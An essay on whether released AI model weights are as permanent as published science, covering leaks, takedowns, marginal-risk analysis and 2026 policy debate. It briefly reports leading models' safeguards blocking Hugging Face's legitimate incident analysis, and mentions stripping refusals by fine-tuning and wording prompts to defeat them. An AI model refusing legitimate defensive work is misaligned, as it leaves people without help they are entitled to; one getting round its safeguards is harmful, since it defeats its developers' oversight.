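# Do released model weights differ from published scientific knowledge in what becomes permanent?

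## What is released, what is published, and what it means that neither can be taken back

Open-weight release means putting a trained AI model's weights online for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with a short program they are enough to run it. A developer who regrets a release can delete the original page but not the copies on other people's machines. Critics of open release say this calls for unusual caution. Defenders reply that nobody can recall a scientific paper either, and that scientists have always accepted this. The critics answer that readers have to understand a paper and apply it themselves, whereas downloaded weights already work.

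### Weights, and what people do with them

Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. A language model takes in text as numbers, combines them with its weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are numbers that the developer has fixed beforehand, adjusting them while running the model on a great many examples. *Background*, a chapter in a report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines weights as the values a model has learned in pursuit of an objective set by its developer.

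Model weights are stored as ordinary files, though large ones. LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in 2023, came in sizes from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Running a downloaded model takes little code. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* gives one command to install three software libraries, followed by five lines of Python that load the weights and generate an image from a written description.

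Holders of weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. NTIA gives the example of a user adding text from a language or culture that the original training data lacked. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on a modest budget to produce Alpaca, a model that follows instructions. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Someone can train a model to stop refusing requests and pass the altered version on, so modified versions of a release soon circulate alongside copies of the original. Other changes need no new data. Quantization stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and pruning removes some of the weights.

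The companies behind most leading US models keep the weights on their own servers, and users send inputs through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. A company can then see what users ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. NTIA notes that users do get around these controls, by wording prompts to defeat the refusals or by fine-tuning through the API. The company can still respond when this happens, but not once someone else has a copy of the weights.

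The difference showed in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading US models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Straight Arrow News reported in *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* that the company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to contain the break-in. Critics worry that the lack of outside control that helped Hugging Face defend itself could also help attackers.

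An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. In the strict sense, an open-source release also includes the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model, under a licence that allows any use. Meta called its later Llama models open-source, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, objected because Meta's licence prohibits certain uses. The distinction matters less for recall than this dispute suggests, because someone who has only the weights can't reconstruct how the developer made the model but can still run it, fine-tune it and pass it on. Restrictive licences constrain people who intend to obey them, but NTIA concedes that they can be hard to enforce.

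### What a researcher can publish

A research project can produce more than a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the outputs that AI researchers can choose to disclose: basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks (models with their weights) and easy-to-use tools. People use the word "publication" for all of these, which causes a good deal of confusion because a claim that is plainly true of one output, such as that readers must understand it before they can use it, may be false of another.

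LLaMA shows that the items can be released separately. Meta published a paper with the architecture and test results, and released the code for running the model under an open-source licence, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta did not offer a simple tool for the general public, but others did. Ollama, a program for downloading and running models such as Llama on one's own computer, appeared in July 2023. Shevlane and Dafoe had expected this sort of thing. They write that a publication without practical tools is harder for less capable people to apply, but that it often leads to further work that lowers the barrier.

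Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", among people who can apply knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on the type of output. A strong scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups who had not quite reached it on their own. Code matters more to less capable groups, because an expert could have written it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't pay for training. Shevlane and Dafoe's extreme case is exploit code, a program that uses a flaw in other software to make that software do something its owner did not intend. An attacker with the right exploit code needs hardly any expertise.

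*Published knowledge* means findings, methods and data set out for people to read, which have no effect until a reader understands and applies them. *Ready-to-run capability* means something that performs a task when started, even if its user does not understand how it works. An insight is clearly published knowledge, and an easy-to-use tool is clearly ready-to-run capability. Weights are closer to the tool, though they are a file of numbers that still needs a program and a suitable machine. Code is hard to classify because people both read it and run it.

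Withholding a model's weights also does not always keep a similar model from being released. In February 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions, citing the risk of mass-produced fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. They had the skill and computing power needed to get from a paper to a finished model. Their replication shows that this step was small for people like them in 2019, but it does not show how large the step was for someone with neither.

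### Four senses of "permanent"

When people say that a publication is permanent, they may mean any of four things:

- Copies survive. The material still exists on some disk or shelf.
- People can still get them. Someone without special connections can find a copy and obtain it.
- People can still use them. Someone with a copy has the skill, equipment and supporting software to do something with it.
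- Their use still has an effect. Doing that thing changes something, given what everybody else can do by then.

Suppose a journal retracts a paper on a cheap way to synthesise a drug, because the chemists misread their data. Copies survive in libraries and on hard disks, and the journal leaves the article on its site under a retraction notice, so people can still get it. A trained chemist can still carry out the procedure, but it produces no drug, so the use has no effect. Now suppose the journal retracted the paper only because the chemists lacked ethics approval. The procedure still works as well as before, so the paper is permanent in all four senses for anyone with a laboratory and the training to follow it. For anyone else, it is permanent only in the two senses that copies survive and people can get them.

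Weights can likewise persist after people can no longer run them or have little reason to. A model may be stored on a thousand disks while the software that once ran it no longer installs on current machines, or it may still run perfectly but be worse than a newer model at everything it does.

### Withdrawn weights that stayed available

That copies survive is the easiest of the four to check, because developers have several times tried to pull weights back.

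Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers it approved case by case. On March 3 someone posted a link to a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files to one another, so no single server holds them and no single company can stop their distribution. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon in circulation. Users also put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face. Both sites complied with Meta's takedown requests, one of which, quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, called a copy an "unauthorized distribution" of Meta's property.

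The removals didn't stop people from using the model. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak, one user ran the 65-billion-weight version on a single data-centre processor, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion version on a MacBook Pro. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Meta that the full model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In June 2026, the weights of the smallest version were still available on a third party's page, Hugging Face's *LLaMA-7b*. A note there asks visitors to download them only if they already have Meta's approval and have lost their own copy.

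LLaMA's weights leaked, which makes the case a stronger test of whether weights can be recalled than a public release that Meta regretted would have been. Meta had never given the public permission to copy the files, so it had legal grounds to object, and it did so within days.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a set of language models, and put the weights of two of them on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them. The files were gone within hours. The team apologised on Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page, saying it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing required for new models and would re-release soon. By then, several people had downloaded the models and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that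 ran models for customers, had already put the largest one on its own service, as it recounted in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*.

Ten days after the removal, the GitHub user ethanc8 posted a list, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024), and asked anyone who still had the files to upload them. The post included a warning that ethanc8 had not checked the copies against the originals. These traces all date from 2024, so they show that the withdrawal failed at the time, but not how easily someone could find the models today. A developer can still withhold a model before anyone downloads it. The team had promised a third model, with 70 billion weights, for "the coming days", but it had not been uploaded when Microsoft removed the others, so users had no file to save.

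The best evidence that a surviving copy is identical to the original comes from Stable Diffusion. RunwayML, the company that hosted version 1.5 of the image generator, took its page down in August 2024, and software that fetched the model from that address stopped working. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327, a user who wanted to train on the model, asked Hugging Face's forum to restore access, and someone replied with the address of another page that held the same content. The uploaders of Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive of the model, say that one file is "hash-identical" to RunwayML's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight would in practice produce a different code. Another mirror was online in August 2026, two years after the removal.

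Comfy-Org describes the 2022 model as several generations behind and says it keeps the file for purposes such as testing old models. People can still get and run copies, but Comfy-Org does not claim that the model can still add much.

Some people now treat keeping models available as a goal in itself. Pirate Face's *The permanence layer for sovereign AI* offers open models as torrents "that live forever", with a checksum (a code computed from the contents) so that downloaders can confirm what they have. "Forever" is the site's own advertising, since a torrent lasts only as long as somebody keeps sharing it.

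People wanted all of these models, and reporters and archivists took an interest in them for the same reason. A withdrawn model that nobody had copied would leave no similar record, so these cases can't show that every set of weights outlives its withdrawal. GitHub told NTIA that "the default state is obscurity" even for material that anyone may open on the internet, and that wide availability depends on platforms and on people passing things along. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests and other legal means can work, since lawyers can contact the company that rents out the processors.

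Neither side disputes, though, that copies of any important model survive. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that draws up guidelines for AI developers, told NTIA that open release of weights "is irreversible". Hugging Face, which has built its business on open models, told the same agency that weights can pass directly between individuals and through torrents. The senators went further, writing in a letter quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* that open models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They were making a claim about who can get the copies, and they strongly hinted at what those people can do with them.

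The disagreement is about whether a stranger can get an old set of weights as easily as an old journal article, and how much skill and equipment it takes to use each. It is also about whether a model that is several years old still adds anything to what people can do by other means (its marginal risk), once newer models exist and defenders have had time to prepare.

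## The case that every publication is irreversible

In its strongest form, the defenders' comparison between weights and scientific papers runs as follows:

1. Nobody can withdraw a published result. A journal can retract a paper, but its readers still know what was in it.
2. Societies accept this for nearly all science, because they gain far more from open publication than they lose.
3. Released weights are a publication like any other. Nobody can withdraw them, and people gain from having them.
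4. So irreversibility alone is no reason to treat weights differently from papers. The question to ask about a release is what it adds to what people can already do.

This argument is a reconstruction. Defenders of open weights have argued for each step, but none of their best-known statements since 2023 combines the steps into a direct answer to the worry about irreversibility. People who support one step don't always support the next.

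### Who holds which step

Both sides already accept the argument's first step, that releasing weights is irreversible. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, explains that this worries critics because a developer can't recall the weights if someone later finds a dangerous capability in them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, also calls open release irreversible and lists this among five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Irreversibility does distinguish open weights from a model behind an API, but it may not distinguish them from a journal article, and the reconstructed argument depends on the comparison with the article.

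For the second step, defenders mostly cite software rather than science. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, cited to NTIA a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open-source code. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, cite a review of 1,607 code bases, 96 percent of which contained open-source code. They conclude that NTIA should presume that open weights do more good than harm. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, cites the Enlightenment, when societies that had kept education and the vote for an elite began to extend them to everyone.

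These are good reasons for a default, but they are weaker when applied to any one release. The second step includes the qualifier "nearly all," and governments do keep some knowledge secret, such as the design of nuclear weapons. An average over millions of software projects can't show whether a particular model is an exception. CDT itself cautions that the history of open-source software doesn't guarantee that open models will bring all the same benefits.

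Defenders vary most in how they state the third step. Howard, a deep learning researcher, writes, "Models are just software", and objects to people calling the copying of models "proliferation", a word they otherwise keep for nuclear weapons. Hugging Face told NTIA that the risks of open-weight models are in most cases "broadly similar to any other part of a software system". Chilson and Whitehair come closest to treating weights as a text. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and cite a US court that in 1996 counted such code as speech. The court reasoned that recipes and instruction manuals are also purely functional and are still speech.

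That argument is about what a government may restrict, not about how much harm or good a publication does, since the law protects plenty of speech that does damage. And if weights are software, it doesn't follow that they are like published science, because people can use software without learning anything from it. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), writing for Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for open technology, favour open models. But they write in *Comments of Public Knowledge* that releasing weights alone is closer to giving away a compiled program than to open-source software. They meant this as a complaint about developers who publish too little, but it also suggests that weights released on their own are a finished product and a poor substitute for published knowledge.

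Brooks (2025) is the clearest defender of the fourth step, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. He grants that open models may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers an unsafe capability after release, but he asks regulators to treat them like other general-purpose technology. He argues that we would not accept limits on speech, electricity or the web without "specific and compelling evidence of harm". This is very close to the parity argument, but Brooks bases his case on who should carry the burden of proof and does not claim that a paper and a model are permanent in the same way.

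### Asking what a release adds

If the question is what a release adds, someone has to say how to answer it. Kapoor and colleagues do. They compare a release with closed models, search engines and other existing means, and call the difference its marginal risk. A language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but that shows little if the same information is on Wikipedia. Their framework has six steps:

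1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists already, without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

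Kapoor and colleagues examine two cases and reach opposite conclusions. One is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Abusers had used Photoshop for this for years, but open image models let a skilled person fine-tune a model to depict someone specific and pass it on to people with no skill. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, and users easily get around the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues judge the added risk considerable and good defences hard to find, partly because people will go on misusing the models already released even if future ones have robust safeguards.

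Their other case is using models to find software flaws automatically. Attackers and defenders already had tools for this, and defenders could repair the flaws they found. In February 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and they rated the added risk low. That rating now looks too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay, describes AI systems as "maybe superhuman" at hacking and reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

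Kapoor and colleagues had said that the risk would change as models and defences changed, so this doesn't refute their method, but it does show a difficulty in applying it to something permanent. An assessor measures marginal risk with the tools available at the time, and the weights remain in circulation after the assessment is out of date. MIRI (2024), a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, told NTIA that new ways of prompting a model, connecting it to tools or fine-tuning it can raise its abilities after release, in ways that are hard to predict. The marginal risk can also fall over time, as better models appear and defenders catch up.

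The paper applies its framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. It notes that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but can't show by itself that open models increase the danger to society. The paper also acknowledges that its framework gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, ignores what is lost by not releasing a model, and can't account for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

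The idea was still influential. CDT and Public Knowledge both urged NTIA to adopt it in March 2024, in a consultation that drew more than 300 comments (NTIA 2024). In July 2024, NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights at that time, and too little to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed.

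NTIA used irreversibility to decide when the government should look for trouble, though it did not infer from it that anyone should restrict weights. Because harms from open models are hard to undo, it wanted early signs of trouble, and it expected to find many of them in closed models, which usually reach a new capability first. It called the time until open models catch up the "policymaking runway". NTIA reasoned that restrictions work best during that time, since it may be impossible to remove a capability from circulation once an open model has it. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about six months, which gives a government little time to notice a problem, agree on a rule and enforce it.

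### The industry letter of July 2026

The most prominent recent defence of open weights is NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter from technology companies dated July 24. Its 25 signatories include Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Microsoft's later copy adds OpenAI, Google, Amazon and many others, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent limits or bans by the US government. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded three days after the letter with a warning about cyber and biological attacks.

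The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They don't argue that weights are like any other publication. They argue that a ban would be the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', outsiders can't see when a closed model fails, and reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure and concentrates control of critical technology.

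They also want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", which fits badly with their own concession. Once someone has demonstrated a harm from released weights, the developer can no longer do anything about those weights. The demonstration can still guide decisions about the next model, so the demand is reasonable if each release is only a little more dangerous than the last, but much less reasonable if one release could do a great deal of damage.

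The letter cites no studies for its claims about safety, and many signatories have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the processors that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to people who use them. Their financial interests don't make them wrong, and OpenAI also signed, though it earns much of its money from closed models. But the number of signatories is weak evidence about risk. It is better evidence that even the strongest commercial supporters of open weights no longer dispute that release is irreversible, and argue about the remedy instead.

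### How permanence multiplies harm

The parity argument does establish that irreversibility alone is not enough to justify restriction. If it were, it would justify restricting every scientific paper, and almost nobody wants that. So a critic who wants weights withheld needs a reason beyond the fact that they can't be recalled.

Irreversibility still matters because, although it does no harm by itself, it makes any harm last longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a release has a 2 percent chance of proving harmful, and that a harmful release does 10 units of damage a year. The expected harm is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 units a year, and the total depends on how long people have access and on whether the harm fades.

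| After release | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Access ends after three months | 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Access lasts five years at a constant yearly harm | 0.2 × 5 | 1.0 |
| Access lasts five years, and the yearly harm rate halves each year | 0.2 × (1 − 1/32) ÷ ln 2 | about 0.28 |

The first row describes a company that hosts a model, discovers the problem and shuts off access. The second describes weights that people keep using just as harmfully, and the expected harm is twenty times as large although the chance of a bad outcome is the same. In the third row, the weights also can't be recalled, but the harm rate falls smoothly, halving each year, so most of the damage comes early. Even if access lasted forever, the total would only rise to about 0.29.

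The same calculation applies to a paper that describes a dangerous method. The yearly harm depends on how many people are able and willing to use the paper or model, and how much damage each of them does. If a model lets thousands of people use the method without training, the harm that accumulates over time will be larger than if only a few dozen specialists can follow a paper. So the parity argument shifts the dispute to two factual questions: how many people can use a release, and how fast its effect fades.

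Permanence multiplies benefits too, and defenders could emphasize this more than they do. Scientists need to repeat one another's experiments, which they can't do if the model is no longer available. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies undermine this by regularly retiring closed models. Hugging Face adds that a provider may change the model behind an API at any time, sometimes without disclosing the details researchers need. Weights on a researcher's own disk don't change and can't be withdrawn, which is an advantage when the model is good.

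### The value of being able to wait

The gains and losses still differ in one respect. A company that hosts a useful model can keep it running for as long as it likes and publish the weights later, but a company that has published harmful weights can't go back to only hosting them. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a similar choice, between preserving a natural area and developing it, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A preserved area can still be developed if it turns out to be worth little, but a developed area can't be restored if it turns out to have been precious. Arrow and Fisher showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the loss of this choice against going ahead, even if he or she isn't averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value.

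In the invented example, a developer might host the model for three months before publishing the weights. If that is long enough to find out whether the model is harmful, the delay reduces the expected harm from 1.0 to 0.05 units. The delay is then worth it unless people lose more than 0.95 units by going without the weights. If the harm would have halved each year anyway, the delay reduces expected harm by only about 0.23 units, so it is worth it only if people lose less than that.

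All of this assumes that the developer learns something by waiting. MIRI worries that hosted use may not reveal what people can do with a model once they are free to fine-tune it. NTIA raised a related problem when it argued that a ban on release would cut off evidence about the risks and benefits of open models. To some extent, the effects of releasing weights can be learned only by releasing them. A short trial behind an API is therefore less useful than the example suggests for finding dangers that emerge only after release, though it can still catch those that show up in ordinary use.

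Developers can also learn from other people's models. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a gap of a year or two between the most advanced closed models and open ones, so that the world can evaluate and prepare for big risks. Something like this already happens, with a more capable closed model acting as a trial run for the open one. Brooks reports that OpenAI approved the release of its open model GPT-OSS in 2025 partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later.

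Astral Codex Ten argues for letting open releases continue until the first serious harm, at least where the danger is criminals misusing the models. According to the essay, governments hate to pay for precautions but react strongly after a disaster, so a campaign for early restrictions would probably fail, while a wave of hacking or a small biological attack would bring restrictions soon enough. The essay also argues that the risk will grow gradually. AI will make such an attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so the harm to the first victims will serve as a warning.

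A ban at that point would stop the next model but leave the existing ones in circulation, so the plan works only if the models already released are mild. That requires danger to grow in small steps, with an incident at each. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that no one might attempt one between the mild stage and the severe one. It expects hacking to raise the alarm anyway. Its argument does not cover a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which it expects to give no warning.

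### What withholding can make permanent

Defenders of open release respond to the option-value argument by saying that withholding can also be hard to reverse. Howard, arguing against proposals to license the most advanced models, writes that the effects of such rules "may turn out to be impossible to undo". If only a few companies have full access to powerful models, he argues, they can use them to build better models faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. They also gain money and influence, which they can use to defend the rules that protect them. Howard too wants society to "preserve optionality", but he thinks licensing, not release, would destroy it.

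Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, predicts "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of firms. He points out that by August 2025 people had shared over 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Llama and 160,000 from Qwen, the open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that if the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories, there is no open research ecosystem left.

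Some of that research requires weights. Hugging Face gives the example of measuring a model's energy use, which researchers do by running it on hardware they control. Studies of what a model has memorised, or of its hidden biases, need access to its internal workings that an API often doesn't provide. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports that EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, called restrictions a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit.

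How long the harm from withholding lasts depends on who withholds. One developer who waits six months can publish in the seventh, and others can then do much of the postponed research. A licensing law is harder to undo, because the firms it favours will lobby to keep it. Howard's argument is therefore much stronger against laws than against delaying a single release. Brooks discusses a middle case that Howard doesn't. If every leading company separately keeps its best models closed, the result may resemble a licensing regime even though no one has passed a licensing law.

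Releasing weights also does not guarantee the benefits that defenders expect. Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. CDT notes that Google used open-source software in its mobile operating system and browser to strengthen its own position.

The benefits of releasing model weights, like the risks, depend on what the release adds to the open models already available. If a comparable open model exists, withholding another one does little harm to researchers, and releasing it does little to help attackers. The benefits and risks are both larger when a model can do something that no open model could do before. That is also when people know least about what it will be used for, and when an irreversible choice is hardest to make well.

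## The case that weights are a working capability

Critics of open release answer the comparison with papers by asking how much work is left for the person who gets a copy.

Someone who has only the published research still has much work to do to build a leading language model. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) lists some of this research. Google described the transformer, the design behind all the most powerful language models, in 2017. OpenAI explained how it uses human feedback to train models to follow instructions. Google also published its "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which help a developer decide how large a model to train, and on how much text, with a given amount of computing power. A reader has to find these papers, understand them and work out what they omit, then collect the text, obtain thousands of processors and hire engineers to keep them running. The model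 may still turn out badly. Even companies struggle to build leading models. Mistral, a French developer, kept the weights of its best model private in 2024 after releasing those of its earlier ones. Its chief executive asked for patience, saying that 1,500 of NVIDIA's H100 processors "only got us that far".

Someone who downloads weights skips all of this, because the developer has already done the work and paid for it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Two master's students could repeat the work behind GPT-2 in 2019, but students can't raise that much. Someone who has the weights pays only to run the model. Withers says that releasing weights gives "a significant head start" to people who can't or won't train such a model themselves.

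Anyone can read a published paper about a dangerous method, but only people who can complete the work can use it, whereas released weights come with that work already done. If the model really can do the dangerous thing, critics can accept that all publication is irreversible and still think it is worse to be unable to take back weights than a paper.

Defenders rely on the same fact. Bengio and colleagues point out that groups with little money can study and adapt models they could never have trained. Not having to train a model helps these groups as much as it helps an attacker.

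### What a hosted service can still do

Critics often support their case by listing what a developer can no longer do after releasing weights. Toh and Jain (2026) give a full list in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit how many requests users send, detect unusual activity, cut off accounts, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and discontinue the model.

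Anthropic, which hosts the Claude models, used several of these powers in 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

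Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a model can give every user a fix at once, while the developer of an open model can't guarantee that anyone will adopt one. Papers have the same problem, since people who saved the original may never see a published correction.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer or author can watch how people use it | Yes | No | No |
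| The developer or author can block a particular user | Yes | No | No |
| The developer or author can update every copy | Yes | No | No |
| The developer or author can shut it down | Yes | No | No |
| People can use it without understanding how it works | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Developers lose control of model weights once they release them, just as they lose control of published papers, but they keep control of hosted models. So if weights are more dangerous to publish than papers, it must be because they need less work before someone can use them.

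Critics don't always keep these comparisons apart, mostly because they are answering a different question. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a boundary after which the developer loses the powers of a host: the public release of the weights. Comparing hosting with release is right for a company choosing between them, but it doesn't answer someone who asks why scientists may publish irreversibly and AI developers may not.

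Hosting also gives less control than the table suggests. Willison quotes a warning in the July 2026 industry letter that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail". Bengio and colleagues write that thieves who copied a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards, though they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. And a company that shuts down a model can't take back the answers it has already given, which are as permanent as any paper that a reader has saved.

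### Readiness is a matter of degree

The most serious objection is that being "ready to run" is a matter of degree. Scientists publish plenty of material that is partly ready for use. A dataset is ready to analyse, a laboratory recipe gives the steps in order, and researchers often post software that does a whole calculation. Weights are not completely ready either. Withers notes that running or fine-tuning the largest models isn't feasible on consumer hardware. If a model refuses dangerous requests, an attacker also has to get round the refusals. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and worry mainly about the highly motivated ones.

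This objection rules out treating all papers one way and all weights another. A small model that writes bad poetry is ready to run but harmless, while a detailed recipe with working software attached might endanger many people. But it doesn't show that the difference is small. Someone who has read the Chinchilla paper still needs hundreds of millions of dollars to produce a leading model, while someone who has downloaded the weights of one needs a powerful enough computer or the money to rent one.

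Although weights are ready to use, Withers argues that insights about a model's design and training can have "a more enduring impact." He says leading Chinese laboratories used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed similarly. People can keep using an insight to build better models after newer models have surpassed the original. But releasing weights also reveals the model's design, so this argument helps the defenders less than it might seem to.

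Some critics compare weights to ready-to-use weapons. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who once campaigned for openness, told Transformer that releasing weights is like giving away a bomb with no sure way to defuse it (*Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, once compared it to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). Unlike a bomb, a language model has many uses, most of them harmless. The comparison depends on the model being able to do the dangerous ones for an untrained person, which the two sides dispute.

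Hinton has also contrasted weights with source code. According to *Expertos en IA debaten la regulación*, a report by the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3, he said at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026 that open source lets people inspect and change software, whereas open weights make it easier to misuse models that were expensive to train. He added that opponents of open weights had already lost. The Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, includes similar remarks but not the same contrast. In it, he called releasing the weights of large models "crazy" because people can fine-tune them. He later said that neural networks are "not like computer code", but he was explaining why their behaviour is hard to predict.

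Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist on the same panel in Las Vegas, came closer to comparing weights with science. She pointed out that papers on nuclear physics are public, while governments regulate uranium. She used this to argue for degrees of openness, and did not say that weights correspond to uranium. Anyone who has weights can copy them for almost nothing, which is not true of uranium.

### What the critics want done

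Most of the critics' recent proposals stop short of a ban. Dario Amodei set out his position in a post for Anthropic on July 27, 2026, just after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration had considered taking action against such models. It also reports that after Anthropic declined to sign the industry letter, the company's critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business.

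Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone can download them. His lesser concerns are that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they don't reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks open models may pose more of these risks than closed ones, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and released weights "cannot be withdrawn". But he argues that stopping US businesses from using open models would not reduce these risks, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

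These reasons all compare open models with hosted ones. Amodei's discussion of biology bears more directly on how models differ from papers. He worries that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years. A model that could do this would supply much of the skill that a paper leaves to the reader. Amodei wants tests to settle whether the worry is justified.

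He proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says the testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. If an open model failed, its weights would presumably stay private, so his proposal could prevent particular releases even though he opposes a ban on open models as a category. He also wants to keep powerful chips from China. Chips fit Li's comparison with uranium better than weights do, because they are physical objects that a government can try to stop at a border.

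Anthropic has a financial interest in this debate because it sells closed models, but some developers of open models say similar things. Four days after Amodei's post, Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released two open-weight models, acknowledged in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that the misuse risks are real and that release is irreversible. The company favours testing and staged release, and is studying whether developers can remove dangerous capabilities without making a model less capable in general. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the critics' case, was stricter. As Toh and Jain summarise it, the paper recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems, and proposed staged release and controlled access as ways to keep many of the benefits.

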